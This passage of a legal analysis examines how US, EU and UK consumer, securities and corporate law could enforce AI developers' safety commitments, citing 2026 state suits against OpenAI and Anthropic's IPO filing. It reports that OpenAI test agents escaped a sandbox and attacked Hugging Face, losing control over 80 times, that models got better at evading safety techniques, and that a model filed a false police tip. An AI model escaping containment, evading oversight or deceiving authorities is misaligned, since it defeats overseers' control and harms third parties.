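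Until 2004, anyone could sue under these laws on behalf of the public. Voters ended that with Proposition 64, which requires private plaintiffs to have lost money or property because of the violation. The loss can be small. In *Kwikset v. Superior Court* (2011), the California Supreme Court let customers sue over locks that were labeled "Made in U.S.A." but contained foreign parts. Even though the locks worked, it was enough that the customers said they would not have bought them otherwise.

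This reasoning would help someone who subscribed to a chatbot because its developer claimed to use outside testers. Under *Kwikset*, the subscription fee can be the loss, even if the chatbot works just as well without the testing. But the customer must have relied on the claim, and Musk's false advertising case failed on that requirement. Few subscribers could truthfully say they read about a capability threshold before paying. People who use a free chatbot would have even more trouble because they paid nothing.

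Private plaintiffs can't get damages under either statute, but they can recover some or all of what they paid and ask for an injunction. Arbitration clauses are less of an obstacle here than in contract claims, because the California Supreme Court held in *McGill v. Citibank* (2017) that a company cannot make its customers give up the right to seek an injunction protecting the public.

People who say that a chatbot injured them may add an unfair competition claim to their other claims. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) combines one with claims for product liability, negligence and negligent undertaking, the doctrine in section 324A of the Restatement.

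The District of Columbia's law goes further and lets some nonprofits sue on behalf of consumers. The environmental group Earth Island Institute sued Coca-Cola under it because the company had advertised its recycling goals and commitment to sustainability while producing huge amounts of plastic waste. A trial judge dismissed the case because the statements were aspirational. In 2024 the District's highest court revived it, holding that even aspirational statements can mislead consumers about what a company is doing now. A watchdog such as The Midas Project might be able to make the same argument about an AI company's safety statements, if it met the law's requirements for nonprofit plaintiffs.

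### Florida's suit against OpenAI

Florida sued OpenAI and Sam Altman on June 1, 2026, in a state court in Highlands County. The complaint has ten counts, including deception, negligence and fraud. Among the claims that the state says are false or misleading are that:

- safety is "core to our mission"
- "ChatGPT helps keep teens safe by default"
- ChatGPT can reliably carry out complex tasks, with advertisements showing it helping to run a 2,000-acre farm
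- ChatGPT goes through adequate safety testing

OpenAI could plausibly call the statement about its mission puffery. The statement about teenagers is more specific, and Florida cites deaths and research on chatbots' advice to young people as evidence against it. The allegation about testing is the most similar to a safety commitment, but it would be much easier to prove if Florida had quoted an advertisement or product page in which OpenAI told consumers how it tests its models, and Florida does not.

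Florida's complaint cites OpenAI's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework, but not the White House or Seoul commitments. Florida says the framework required extensive evaluation of high-risk systems by specialists and outside auditors. It alleges that OpenAI tested GPT-4o for one week instead of the months needed, so that it could launch the model a day before Google released a competing one. Florida also says that OpenAI's preparedness team later admitted the process had been "squeezed".

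Florida also cites OpenAI's promise to give its Superalignment team 20% of its computing power, and alleges that the team got only 1% to 2%. OpenAI might reply that these percentages are of different totals. The promise covered only the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023, and a fast-growing company could keep such a promise with a much smaller share of its later capacity. The state would need internal records to settle the point.

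Florida uses the framework and the computing pledge mainly as evidence that OpenAI put profit ahead of safety. It does not include either in its complaint's list of deceptive statements, so a court could rule for Florida without deciding whether either is enforceable.

Florida wants civil penalties, damages (including punitive damages), and a permanent injunction against the practices it describes. On September 28 it also asked for a temporary injunction. *Stop calling it safe* (Stan, 2026) reports that the temporary injunction would stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails and keep minors off ChatGPT. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, lists the motion as under deliberation, and the judge does not appear to have ruled on it.

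### The eight suits of October 14

On October 14, 2026, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own courts. According to Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026), they accuse the company of misleading consumers about ChatGPT's safety and failing to disclose known risks. They allege that OpenAI designed the chatbot to be overly agreeable and to simulate compassion, and that it can reinforce delusions and give dangerous medical advice. Opsahl's *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (2026) reports that Iowa also objects in its petition to the lack of proper warnings and restrictions, particularly for children.

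Xinhua's account does not mention the White House commitments, the Seoul commitments or OpenAI's framework. The allegations it describes are mostly about what ChatGPT tells its users, so the states do not need those documents to argue that OpenAI misrepresented the product.

The states are seeking penalties, damages and changes to ChatGPT. Some also want to restrict the development of self-improving models unless OpenAI can demonstrate that the models are aligned with human values. This condition resembles the test promise, except that a judge would impose it. The restriction is an awkward remedy for deception, because a court can usually just order a company to correct a misleading statement about a chatbot. The states would have a better chance of getting it if they proved that developing such models was itself unfair or dangerous. Even then, the order would need to explain how OpenAI could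 demonstrate alignment. A judge who agreed with the *LabMD* decision might find "aligned with human values" too vague to enforce.

OpenAI says it has introduced parental controls and other protections for young people, and will work with the states on industry-wide policies. None of the eight courts appears to have ruled on the merits.

An earlier Iowa case against the online game platform Roblox suggests which safety claims can survive a motion to dismiss. The Iowa Attorney General reported that the court let the state pursue its claim that Roblox had falsely promised a "safety review of every uploaded image, audio, and video file". That is a definite statement about a company's own safety process, like a claim that outside experts test every major model. The court also rejected the argument that Iowa's consumer fraud law did not cover Roblox because the platform is free to play. This should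 help the state against OpenAI, since many people use ChatGPT without paying.

### California's suit over the Hugging Face attack

California's case is the closest of the ten to the test promise, because it is about models that OpenAI had not released. In July 2026, agents running on experimental OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In early August, 15 states demanded more transparency from OpenAI, according to the Iowa Attorney General's *Attorney General Brenna Bird Leads Coalition Demanding Transparency from OpenAI* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued on November 16.

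California Attorney General Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI misled its customers and the public about how it develops models. OpenAI had assured them that it strictly controlled and constantly oversaw its experiments, and that its sandboxes (isolated test environments) were secure enough to contain the models. Bonta alleges that OpenAI missed or ignored signs in the weeks before the attack that its agents had escaped, and that it discovered the attack only when Hugging Face told it days later. He also says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

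The complaint's introduction alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", but it does not cite the White House or Seoul commitments or name the Preparedness Framework. Breaking an internal policy doesn't deceive people who have never seen the policy, but the breach can help prove that a public assurance was false, as in the FTC's case against Eli Lilly.

If the court accepts that statements about internal testing could mislead OpenAI's customers, AI companies will find it harder to argue that a model in training has no consumers, which would help a state suing over the test promise. But California can point to an actual attack on another company, whereas a developer that trains a model past a promised threshold may not have harmed anyone yet.

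California also claims that OpenAI's conduct is a public nuisance, meaning an unreasonable interference with a right the whole community shares, such as public safety. This claim does not require a false statement. California courts have held companies liable for public nuisance because they promoted lead paint for use in homes while knowing it was dangerous, and ordered them to pay for removing the hazard. It is unclear whether risky AI experiments would also qualify. A broken safety promise could help show that the company understood the danger, but the state would not have to prove that anyone had read the promise.

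Bonta wants the court to make OpenAI change its practices and give up any profits from the conduct (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). The suit also seeks civil penalties. OpenAI replied that the state was singling it out for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and that it has published technical reports and strengthened its safeguards since the attack. The case is less than three weeks old, and the court does not appear to have ruled.

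The two sides also disagree about access to evidence. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, while the company says it has engaged constructively with his office. A company can delay a case for months by resisting a state's demands for documents.

### Are safety statements protected speech?

OpenAI may argue that the First Amendment protects what it has said about safety. The most relevant California precedent is *Kasky v. Nike*. In the 1990s, critics accused Nike's suppliers in Asia of underpaying and mistreating their workers. Nike answered in press releases and in letters to newspapers, university presidents, and athletic directors. Marc Kasky, a California activist, sued Nike in 1998 under the state's unfair competition and false advertising laws, alleging that many of these answers were false.

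Two lower courts ruled for Nike because they thought it was taking part in a public debate. In 2002 the California Supreme Court reversed them by four votes to three. It considered who was speaking, whom they were addressing, and what the speech was about. Nike sold shoes, was addressing people who bought them or might influence buyers, and was making factual claims about its own operations. The court therefore held that the speech was commercial and allowed Kasky's case to go ahead.

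Most of this reasoning fits an AI company that sells subscriptions. The court's definition of a commercial audience included reporters and reviewers who were likely to repeat the message to customers, which would weaken a company's argument that it wrote its framework for researchers and officials. The content of the statement would matter more than its audience. The court said that Nike's views on globalization, or on what standards companies ought to meet abroad, would still be fully protected. Similarly, an AI company's opinion that governments should regulate frontier models is not commercial speech, but a statement that it tests every model in a secure sandbox probably is. A forecast of when AI will become dangerous would be closer to an opinion, even if it appeared in the same document.

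The dissenting judges objected that Nike's critics could speak freely while Nike risked liability for its mistakes. This is a serious concern for AI safety too, because a company that fears lawsuits may publish less about its failures. When the US Supreme Court dismissed Nike's appeal in 2003, Justice Breyer wrote in dissent that the company would probably have won. Nike then settled for $1.5 million, to be paid to the Fair Labor Association, a workplace monitoring group, so no court decided whether its statements were false.

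*Kasky* binds the San Francisco judge hearing California's case, but not the judges in the other nine states. Kasky himself probably could not bring the same suit today, because he did not claim to have lost money, and Proposition 64 has since required private plaintiffs to show that they did. The attorney general does not have to meet that requirement. He is also exempt from California's anti-SLAPP law, which lets defendants ask a judge early on to throw out weak cases that target their speech.

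### Europe's rule on codes of conduct

The EU's 2005 Unfair Commercial Practices Directive deals directly with broken voluntary commitments. Under Article 6(2)(b), a company can mislead consumers by breaking a code of conduct it has undertaken to follow. Authorities do not have to show that the company was insincere when it signed. But the conditions are strict, and they would apply differently to the test promise and to a Seoul signatory that never published a safety framework.

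| Condition | Seoul promise to publish a framework | Test promise |
|---|---|---|
| The company undertook to be bound by a code of conduct | Probably met | Doubtful if the promise appears only in the company's own policy |
| The commitment is firm and can be verified | Met | Met if the company specified the evaluations and safeguards |
| The company indicates in its dealings with consumers that it is bound by the code | Depends on its marketing | Depends on its marketing |
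| The practice is likely to make the average consumer take a decision they would not otherwise have taken | Hard to show | Hard to show |

Mistral is a good example for the Seoul column because it is a French company that sells a chatbot to consumers and had still not published a framework in late 2025. The directive defines a code of conduct as an agreement or set of rules, not imposed by law, that governs the behavior of traders who undertake to be bound by it. The Seoul commitments fit that definition reasonably well. Mistral might argue that a "voluntary" commitment was never binding, but accepting that argument would defeat the purpose of a rule about voluntary codes.

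What Mistral told its customers is a harder question. If the company never mentioned the commitments to consumers, Article 6(2)(b) would not apply, however clear the breach. Appearing on the British government's list of signatories would not be enough, because that list is not Mistral's marketing. A company that advertises its membership therefore takes on more legal risk than one that signs without publicizing it.

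A regulator would also have to show that the company's statement was likely to influence a decision by the average consumer. EU law interprets "decision" broadly. In *Trento Sviluppo* (2013), the EU's Court of Justice held that it includes the decision to enter a shop, so opening a chatbot's sign-up page might count. But EU law has no equivalent of the FTC's presumption that express claims are material. The directive also protects only people acting outside their trade or profession, which excludes business customers, who are the most likely to read a safety framework.

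On the test promise, the company could argue that its framework is an internal policy, not a code. A regulator has a good reply if the company also signed the Seoul commitments, because the framework supplies the thresholds for the promise in Paragraph IV of those commitments. The two documents together may form a verifiable commitment.

Vague wording would help the company more under Article 6(2)(b) than under Section 5. In February 2026 The Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing its GPT-5.3-Codex model without safeguards that the Preparedness Framework required for models with high cybersecurity risk. OpenAI said this reading of the framework was wrong but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous", according to Fortune (2026). The FTC might still be able to hold a company to one reading of such wording, but under Article 6(2)(b) the company could argue that the ambiguity shows the commitment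 was never firm.

A regulator can avoid the argument about codes by using Article 6(1), which bans false or deceptive information about "the extent of the trader's commitments". This would be the simpler claim if the test promise stayed on a product page after the company had broken it. Article 12 could also help, because it lets a court or authority, where appropriate, require a company to prove that its factual claims are accurate and treat them as inaccurate if it does not. A company that said its models were below a threshold could then lose because it had no evaluation to support the claim.

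### Who enforces the European rules?

National authorities and courts apply the directive, and countries can also let consumer groups and competitors sue. Such suits are a major part of enforcement in Germany. A developer that kept an expensive safety promise might therefore be able to sue a rival that advertised the same promise and broke it. EU law also requires countries to give consumers harmed by unfair practices access to compensation or other remedies. When several countries act together against a widespread violation, the maximum fine must be at least 4% of the company's annual turnover in those countries.

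The closest examples concern labor standards. In 2010 a consumer association in Hamburg sued the supermarket chain Lidl, which had advertised that it supported fair working conditions and belonged to a voluntary program for monitoring suppliers. The association relied on reports of poor conditions at factories in Bangladesh. Lidl soon agreed to withdraw the advertisements. It did not have to improve the factories, so the case has the same limitation as an FTC order that only forbids false claims.

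Samsung, which later made the Seoul commitments, faced a similar complaint in France. Campaign groups said that conditions at its factories and suppliers in Asia contradicted the ethical commitments on its website. In 2019 an investigating judge placed Samsung's French subsidiary under formal investigation for misleading commercial practices. An appeal court ended the case in 2021 because the groups lacked the official approval needed to bring it. French prosecutors and judges were evidently willing to consider that a voluntary ethics policy could mislead consumers, but the case ended without a ruling on whether Samsung's policy had done so.

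The EU has recently tightened its rules on companies' promises about the future, but only for environmental promises. Since September 2026, a company that advertises its future environmental performance has needed a detailed, realistic plan with measurable targets, and an independent expert must check the plan regularly. A similar rule for AI safety would address much of the vagueness in current frameworks. At present, a company can advertise that it will stop if its AI reaches a dangerous capability without publishing any plan for doing so.

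### Britain's larger fines

The UK kept a similar rule on codes of conduct after leaving the EU, which is now in the Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024. Breaking a firm and verifiable commitment in a code can be a misleading action if the company has indicated it is bound by the code and the practice is likely to affect the average consumer's decision. Falsely claiming to have signed a code is automatically unfair, even without proof that the claim affected anyone.

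Since April 2025, the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) has been able to decide for itself that a company has broken these rules, where it previously had to go to court. It can fine a company up to 10% of its worldwide turnover, or £300,000 if that is higher. A developer with an annual worldwide turnover of £20 billion could be fined up to £2 billion for a first violation. The CMA can also order a company to change its conduct and compensate consumers. The company can appeal to a court.

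In August 2025, sixty members of the UK Parliament signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google had made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March but did not publish a detailed safety report until weeks later. The company said it was meeting its commitments. The accusation would have been difficult to pursue as a legal claim, because the Seoul commitments cover transparency but set no deadline for reporting on a new model. A CMA case would also have needed evidence that Google had cited the commitments to consumers and that the delay was likely to affect their choices. The CMA does not appear to have opened a case.

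No other British or European regulator appears to have used these rules to enforce an AI safety commitment. The CMA's first cases under its new powers, announced in November 2025, were about online pricing. Italy's competition authority came closer in 2025, when it investigated the Chinese developer DeepSeek under consumer law for not warning users clearly enough that its chatbot could give false answers. It closed the case after the company promised to improve the warnings. The case was about what people needed to know about a product they were using, which is far easier to connect to a consumer's decision than an unreleased model's capabilities.

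## Can investors sue when a company breaks a safety commitment?

Investors are better placed than customers to complain about a model still in training. A share's value depends on the company's future earnings, so the model can matter to shareholders long before any customer sees it.

US investors have two main federal claims. The Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 10b-5 bans deception in the purchase or sale of securities. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes a company liable for errors in its registration statement, the document it files before selling shares to the public. Both concern what the company told investors, so breaking a safety commitment does not by itself violate either of them, but falsely telling investors that the company has kept it might.

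### What does an investor have to prove?

Under Rule 10b-5, a private claimant has to prove that:

1. The company made a false or misleading statement about something material.
2. It knew that the statement was misleading, or was reckless about it.
3. The claimant bought or sold securities, and the statement was connected with that kind of trading.
4. The claimant relied on the statement.
5. The claimant lost money because of it.

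Knowledge or recklessness is often the hardest element to prove. The complaint must set out facts that make dishonesty at least as likely as any innocent explanation, and Congress generally bars discovery until the judge rules on a motion to dismiss. An investor suing over the test promise would therefore probably need a leaked evaluation, a former employee's account or a regulator's findings before filing.

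Investors in a listed company can prove reliance much more easily than consumers can. The Supreme Court held in *Basic v. Levinson* (1988) that courts can presume reliance, because the price of a widely traded share reflects public information. An investor can therefore sue over a safety framework without having read it.

Rule 10b-5 also covers shares in private companies, and frontier developers have raised huge sums privately. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic had raised about $141 billion by the time it filed to go public. But private investors have no public market price to point to, so they must show that they personally relied on the statement. A fund that asked about safety testing before investing could show this, unless it signed an agreement saying it relied only on the promises in the contract.

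Section 11 applies only to shares that a company has registered for sale. The investor must show that the registration statement misstated a material fact, or left out one that the law required or that readers needed to avoid being misled. The investor does not have to show that the company was dishonest or even careless. Directors and the banks that sell the shares can also be liable, but they can avoid liability by proving that they investigated properly. That gives the banks a reason to check a developer's safety claims before an offering.

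| | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|
| Which statements? | Any public or private statement connected with trading in the securities | The registration statement, as it stood when it took effect |
| Who can sue? | Buyers and sellers, including in private sales | Buyers who can trace their shares to the registration statement |
| State of mind | Knowledge or recklessness | Irrelevant for the company |
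| Reliance | Required, but often presumed for listed shares | Usually not required |
| Loss | The investor must prove that the misstatement caused it | The company can reduce damages by proving that something else caused it |
| Time limit | Two years from discovery and five from the violation | One year from discovery and three from the offering |

Tracing shares can be a serious obstacle. In *Slack v. Pirani* (2023), the Supreme Court confirmed that a Section 11 claimant must have bought shares issued under the registration statement they are suing over. Early buyers may be able to show this easily, but once employees and earlier investors start selling unregistered shares on the same exchange, it becomes difficult to tell registered shares from unregistered ones.

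### Which safety statements count?

Investors have often lost cases about codes of conduct. In *Retail Wholesale v. Hewlett-Packard* (2017), shareholders sued after HP's chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned over inaccurate expense reports and his relationship with a contractor. HP had promoted its ethics code while he was breaking it. The Ninth Circuit rejected the claim because the code described how employees should behave and did not guarantee that they always would.

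Investor suits over general claims of compliance have not been much more successful. The health insurer Cigna told investors that it had policies and procedures for complying with Medicare rules. Federal officials later found serious failures and temporarily stopped it from enrolling new Medicare customers. In *Singh v. Cigna* (2019), the federal appeals court in New York held that no reasonable investor would have relied on such generic statements.

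Investors have had more success suing over specific statements about safety. After an explosion killed 29 people at a Massey Energy coal mine in West Virginia in 2010, investors alleged that the company had praised its safety record and reported accident rates that were too low. A federal judge let the case proceed in 2012, and Massey's new owner later settled it for $265 million. Investors also sued BP over the Deepwater Horizon disaster, which killed 11 workers. A judge in Houston dismissed claims about many of BP's statements but allowed others, including an allegation that the company had said its new safety management system covered more rigs than it did.

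Massey and BP made checkable statements to investors about a subject central to their business. A statement that outside experts tested a particular model before release would probably meet that standard too, but "We are committed to developing AI responsibly" would not. An AI company would no doubt describe its whole safety framework as an aspirational code like HP's, but that argument is weaker if the framework sets definite thresholds, particularly if the company claims to have followed it.

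Many claims about AI safety are opinions, such as a company's statement that it believes its safeguards are adequate. The Supreme Court explained in *Omnicare* (2015), a Section 11 case, that an opinion can mislead investors even if the company sincerely holds it. Its example was a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer. Similarly, investors might expect a developer that calls a model safe to have run the relevant evaluations, and to disclose any opposite conclusion its own safety team had reached.

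The test promise is harder to sue over under Section 11, because a court asks whether the registration statement was accurate when it took effect. Breaking a sincere promise a year later is not enough. The investor would have to show that the company never intended to keep the promise, had already broken it by then, or had no means of detecting the threshold. A claim about a promise may therefore depend on what the company intended, even though Section 11 does not generally require proof of dishonesty.

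### Silence, warnings and predictions

A company that breaks a commitment might say nothing about it. In *Macquarie v. Moab* (2024), investors complained that an infrastructure company had not told them that new shipping rules threatened its fuel storage business. The Supreme Court unanimously held that a pure omission does not violate the part of Rule 10b-5 that covers misleading statements, even if another rule required the company to disclose the information, but that a half-truth can. In the Court's example, a child who eats a whole cake and doesn't tell his parents has made a pure omission, while one who tells them only that he had dessert has told a half-truth.

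Under this decision, a developer that never discusses its safety framework with investors could break the test promise without disclosing it and face little risk under that part of the rule. But if it tells investors how carefully it follows the framework and leaves out the breach, it has told a half-truth. Section 11 is stricter because it also covers facts that the company was required to include in the registration statement but left out.

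Investors may also be able to sue when a company describes a risk as hypothetical after it has already occurred. Facebook warned investors in its 2016 annual report that outsiders could misuse its users' data, but it already knew that Cambridge Analytica had done so. The Ninth Circuit held in 2023 that the warning could be misleading, even though Facebook did not yet know whether the incident would harm its business. The Supreme Court agreed to review the decision and then dismissed the appeal without ruling. Other appeals courts have been more sympathetic to companies, but the Ninth Circuit covers California, where several of the leading developers are based.

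Predictions have more protection. A federal law passed in 1995 generally shields a listed company from private claims over forward-looking statements if the company identifies them and adds meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove that the company knew they were false. The law does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering (IPO), so a promise about future safeguards carries more legal risk in an IPO prospectus than in an annual report a year later. Judges can still find that clear warnings kept a prediction in a prospectus from misleading investors, which narrows the difference. Neither protection covers a false statement about the present.

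### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic's IPO has given investors the most detailed description of safety yet from a frontier developer that could be liable for errors in it. The company published its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26 and amended it several times before pricing its shares on November 18. Section 11 applies to the final version, so an error in the October draft would not create liability under it if the company had corrected the error in time.

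The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing took up 93 of its 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. The Chinese business site Huxiu (2026) counted nine risk factors about safety, six of them about AI itself, including weapons development, cyberattacks, autonomous behavior and AI that improves itself. Anthropic also told investors that it would use a Frontier Safety Roadmap and its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy.

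Anthropic published the first version of that framework in September 2023 and had reached version 3.4 by July 2026, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). The company has always reserved the right to revise it, so an investor who bought shares in November could hardly claim to have been promised that the policy would stay the same. They would have a better claim if Anthropic said it was following a particular version when it was not. The policy also provides for risk reports and outside reviews, which will give investors new statements of fact to check.

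One amendment to Anthropic's prospectus is especially relevant to the test promise. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that on November 2 the company added that it "may imminently meet" its policy's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger additional safety rules. By putting a capability threshold in its prospectus, Anthropic has made it harder for any developer to argue that investors do not care about such thresholds. The wording also has to be current, because if a company had already passed a threshold when its registration statement took effect, writing that it "may" do so would present a past event as a future risk.

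Some of the warnings are unusually frank. Anthropic acknowledged that its safeguards are incomplete and "have been" circumvented (ABC News, *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk*, 2026). That wording avoids the mistake Facebook allegedly made. Anthropic also said that its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure how well aligned they are "may decline as a result" (Nolan, *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, 2026). It warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place (Associated Press, *Risks Spelled Out for Anthropic Investors Include Possible Harms From Runaway AI*, 2026).

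Other warnings describe risks as possibilities when they have arguably begun to happen. ABC News quoted a passage about the risk that AI systems could "take harmful actions independently and at scale". In July an Anthropic model had submitted a false tip to Philadelphia police in a homicide investigation. An investor would have a weak claim that "could" was misleading, because one false tip is not harm at scale. Newspapers had also reported the incident before anyone bought shares in the IPO, so the market price would already have reflected it.

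*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic also disclosed its disputes with the government, including the FTC inquiry, the court case over the Pentagon's decision to label the company a supply-chain risk, and the possibility that the Commerce Department would reimpose export controls. If the FTC brings a case and the share price falls, investors will struggle to claim they did not know about the inquiry.

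These disclosures inform investors, but they also protect the company, because someone who buys shares after reading that the safeguards are incomplete cannot easily claim to have believed they were complete. The disclosures protect the company less if it has misstated a fact. If it wrote that it had tested every model and it had not, even long warnings about the dangers of AI would not correct the false statement.

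The same warnings that protect a company from its shareholders may count against it in other lawsuits. Anthropic told investors that its public statements about AI risks "may be used against us in litigation" (Chakravorti, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*). In a negligence case, for example, an injured person could cite the prospectus as evidence that the company foresaw the danger.

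It is less clear how much investors can learn from the warnings about what Anthropic would do under pressure. Mowshowitz, who read the filing closely, thought the company was downplaying the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. He also concluded that it would not slow down alone and that its core business plan was to use AI to improve AI. If he is right, shareholders should not expect the company to give up much revenue to honor a safety commitment that its rivals ignore.

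Developers with large existing businesses have said less. Microsoft warned in its fiscal 2024 annual report that inadequate AI development or deployment practices, by Microsoft or others, could cause incidents that harm individuals, customers or society. The warning was broad and did not specify a capability threshold. That may be reasonable for a company that earns most of its money from other products, but it gives investors much less to check than Anthropic gave them.

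Investors may also be able to sue over statements made outside SEC filings. On its website, Anthropic describes how it is "meeting and working towards" its voluntary commitments. Section 11 doesn't cover that page unless the registration statement incorporates it, but Rule 10b-5 could. The words "working towards" would make the statement difficult to prove false.

### Has anyone sued over AI safety claims?

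No court appears to have decided an investor's claim about a frontier developer's safety commitments, and the SEC does not appear to have brought a case about them. Most securities cases about AI have involved "AI washing", in which a company exaggerates what its AI can do or falsely claims to use AI.

In 2024, for example, the investment advisers Delphia and Global Predictions paid a total of $400,000 to settle SEC charges that they had falsely claimed to use AI. The next year the SEC sued the founder of Nate, a privately held shopping app company that had raised more than $42 million. The agency alleged that he told investors AI was completing customers' purchases when contract workers were doing it by hand. Private investors have brought similar claims under Section 11. In 2025 a federal judge in New York let buyers of shares in GigaCloud, an online marketplace for furniture and other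 large goods, pursue a claim that its registration statement had exaggerated its use of AI.

A false claim that a safety evaluation took place would be much like AI washing, because whether the evaluation happened is also a simple question of fact. A claim that a safeguard is adequate would be harder to test.

Tesla shareholders sued over an AI product that was already on sale, alleging that the company had exaggerated how safe and capable its driver-assistance software was. A federal judge in California dismissed the case in 2024, partly because some of the statements were about future plans and partly because the shareholders had not adequately shown that others were false.

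The SEC can bring a case more easily than private investors can, because it does not have to prove that anyone relied on a statement or lost money. For some violations in the sale of securities, it only has to show negligence. In 2022 Boeing agreed to pay $200 million to settle SEC charges that, after a fatal crash, it had misled investors about the safety of its 737 MAX. The SEC had evidence that an internal Boeing review had identified a safety problem with the plane's flight control software. The SEC can also pay whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the money it collects in cases with sanctions of more than $1 million. This gives an employee who knows about a secret breach a strong reason to report it if the company also misled investors.

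### How much could an investor recover?

Anthropic sold its IPO shares at $83 each (Associated Press, *Anthropic prices its IPO at $83 per share*, 2026), and they closed at just over $97 on the first day of trading (Stan, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*, 2026). Suppose another developer's shares have the same prices, and its registration statement says that it has never trained a model past its threshold without the promised safeguards, but it has.

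Six months later, the shares are still at $97 when a newspaper reveals the truth. Customers leave, regulators open inquiries, and the price drops to $77 and stays there. A general fall in technology shares accounts for $5 of the $20 drop, and the news accounts for the other $15.

| | Bought in the IPO at $83 | Bought on the exchange at $97 |
|---|---|---|
| Most they could recover under Rule 10b-5 | $6 a share | $15 a share |
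| Most they could recover under Section 11 | $6 a share | $6 a share |

The second buyer paid about $15 too much because of the false statement, and can recover that amount under Rule 10b-5 if the company was dishonest or reckless. The IPO buyer may have overpaid by a similar amount, but the law limits these damages to the difference between what an investor paid and the average price over the 90 days after the truth comes out, which here is $6 ($83 minus $77). Section 11 damages are calculated from no more than the offering price, so both buyers are treated as if they had paid $83. Neither could recover twice for the same loss, and the company could try to reduce the Section 11 award by proving that the wider market caused part of the loss.

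These sums become large when many investors sue together. The day before it set its price, Anthropic planned to sell 825 million shares, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). At $6 a share, the Section 11 maximum for an offering of that size would be $4.95 billion. By comparison, a year of daily violations of an FTC order could cost about $19.4 million.

Now suppose the newspaper reports the same breach, but investors are pleased because skipping the safeguards let the company build a model well ahead of its rivals' and win several large contracts. The share price rises from $97 to $110, which is more than either buyer paid. The statement was just as false, and may have been just as dishonest, but the buyers have no damages under Section 11 and cannot prove the loss that Rule 10b-5 requires. This is true even if one of them bought the shares only because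 the company seemed careful.

Someone who sold shares at $97 before the news came out might have a claim, because the company had concealed a valuable model. But that person would be suing over missed profits from the breach, which would do little to enforce the safety commitment.

The buyers might also have a claim later if the missing safeguards led to an accident and the price collapsed, as Massey's did after the mine explosion. Even then, it could be difficult to sue as a class. In *Ludlow v. BP* (2015), a federal appeals court upheld a decision not to let people who bought shares before the Deepwater Horizon spill do so, because their method of calculating damages would have compensated investors who would have bought the shares even if they had known the true risk. Many frontier AI investors might also buy shares despite knowing the risk. Anthropic's buyers paid more than the top of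 its expected price range, $78, after reading that its technology might threaten humanity.

Investor suits therefore work best against a breach that lowers the company's share price. A company is most tempted to break the test promise when it expects to gain, and if investors also expect it to gain, shareholders will probably have no loss to sue over.

### Can shareholders sue the directors?

Shareholders can also bring a derivative suit, suing the directors on the company's behalf. Any money usually goes to the company. In Delaware, where many large US companies are incorporated, directors can be liable if they make no good-faith effort to oversee a critical risk. In 2019 the state's supreme court let such a case proceed against directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream maker whose contaminated products had killed three people. The board had no system for monitoring food safety. In 2021 Boeing's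 directors settled a similar case over the 737 MAX for $237.5 million, which their insurers paid.

Safety is probably as critical to a frontier AI developer as it is to an ice cream maker. But the standard for holding directors liable is demanding, and a board that had received regular safety reports and knowingly chosen to take a risk would usually have a good defense. Investors would normally also have to show that the company was harmed.

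Anthropic's shareholders have another option because it is a public benefit corporation, a type of Delaware company whose directors must consider more than profit. According to the registration statement, its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly "for the long-term benefit of humanity". OpenAI's business has also been a public benefit corporation since 2025.

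If directors broke the test promise in order to beat a rival, a shareholder could argue that they had failed to balance these interests. The argument does not depend on a false statement or a fall in the share price, so it could apply even when the breach made the company more profitable.

Under Delaware law, the shareholders who bring this claim must together own at least 2% of the company's shares or, if it is listed on a national exchange, shares worth at least $2 million, whichever is less. At Anthropic's IPO valuation of $1.5 trillion, 2% would be about $30 billion. Because the company is now listed, $2 million is enough, which is about 20,600 shares at the first day's closing price. Wealthy individuals, pension funds and some long-serving employees could meet that minimum. But derivative claimants must generally have owned shares when the conduct they are challenging took place, so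 an advocacy group could not wait for a breach and then buy shares.

Members of the public cannot bring the claim. Under the statute, directors do not owe them a duty merely because the company has a public purpose or because its conduct affects them.

A claim against the directors would also be hard to win. They satisfy the balancing duty if their decision is informed and disinterested, and a person of sound judgment could approve it. A board would probably win if it had discussed the safeguards, recorded its reasons and decided that falling behind a less careful rival would be worse for humanity. A board that never discussed the safeguards would be more vulnerable. Even a successful claimant would usually get an injunction rather than damages, because directors without a conflict of interest generally aren't personally liable for getting the balance wrong.

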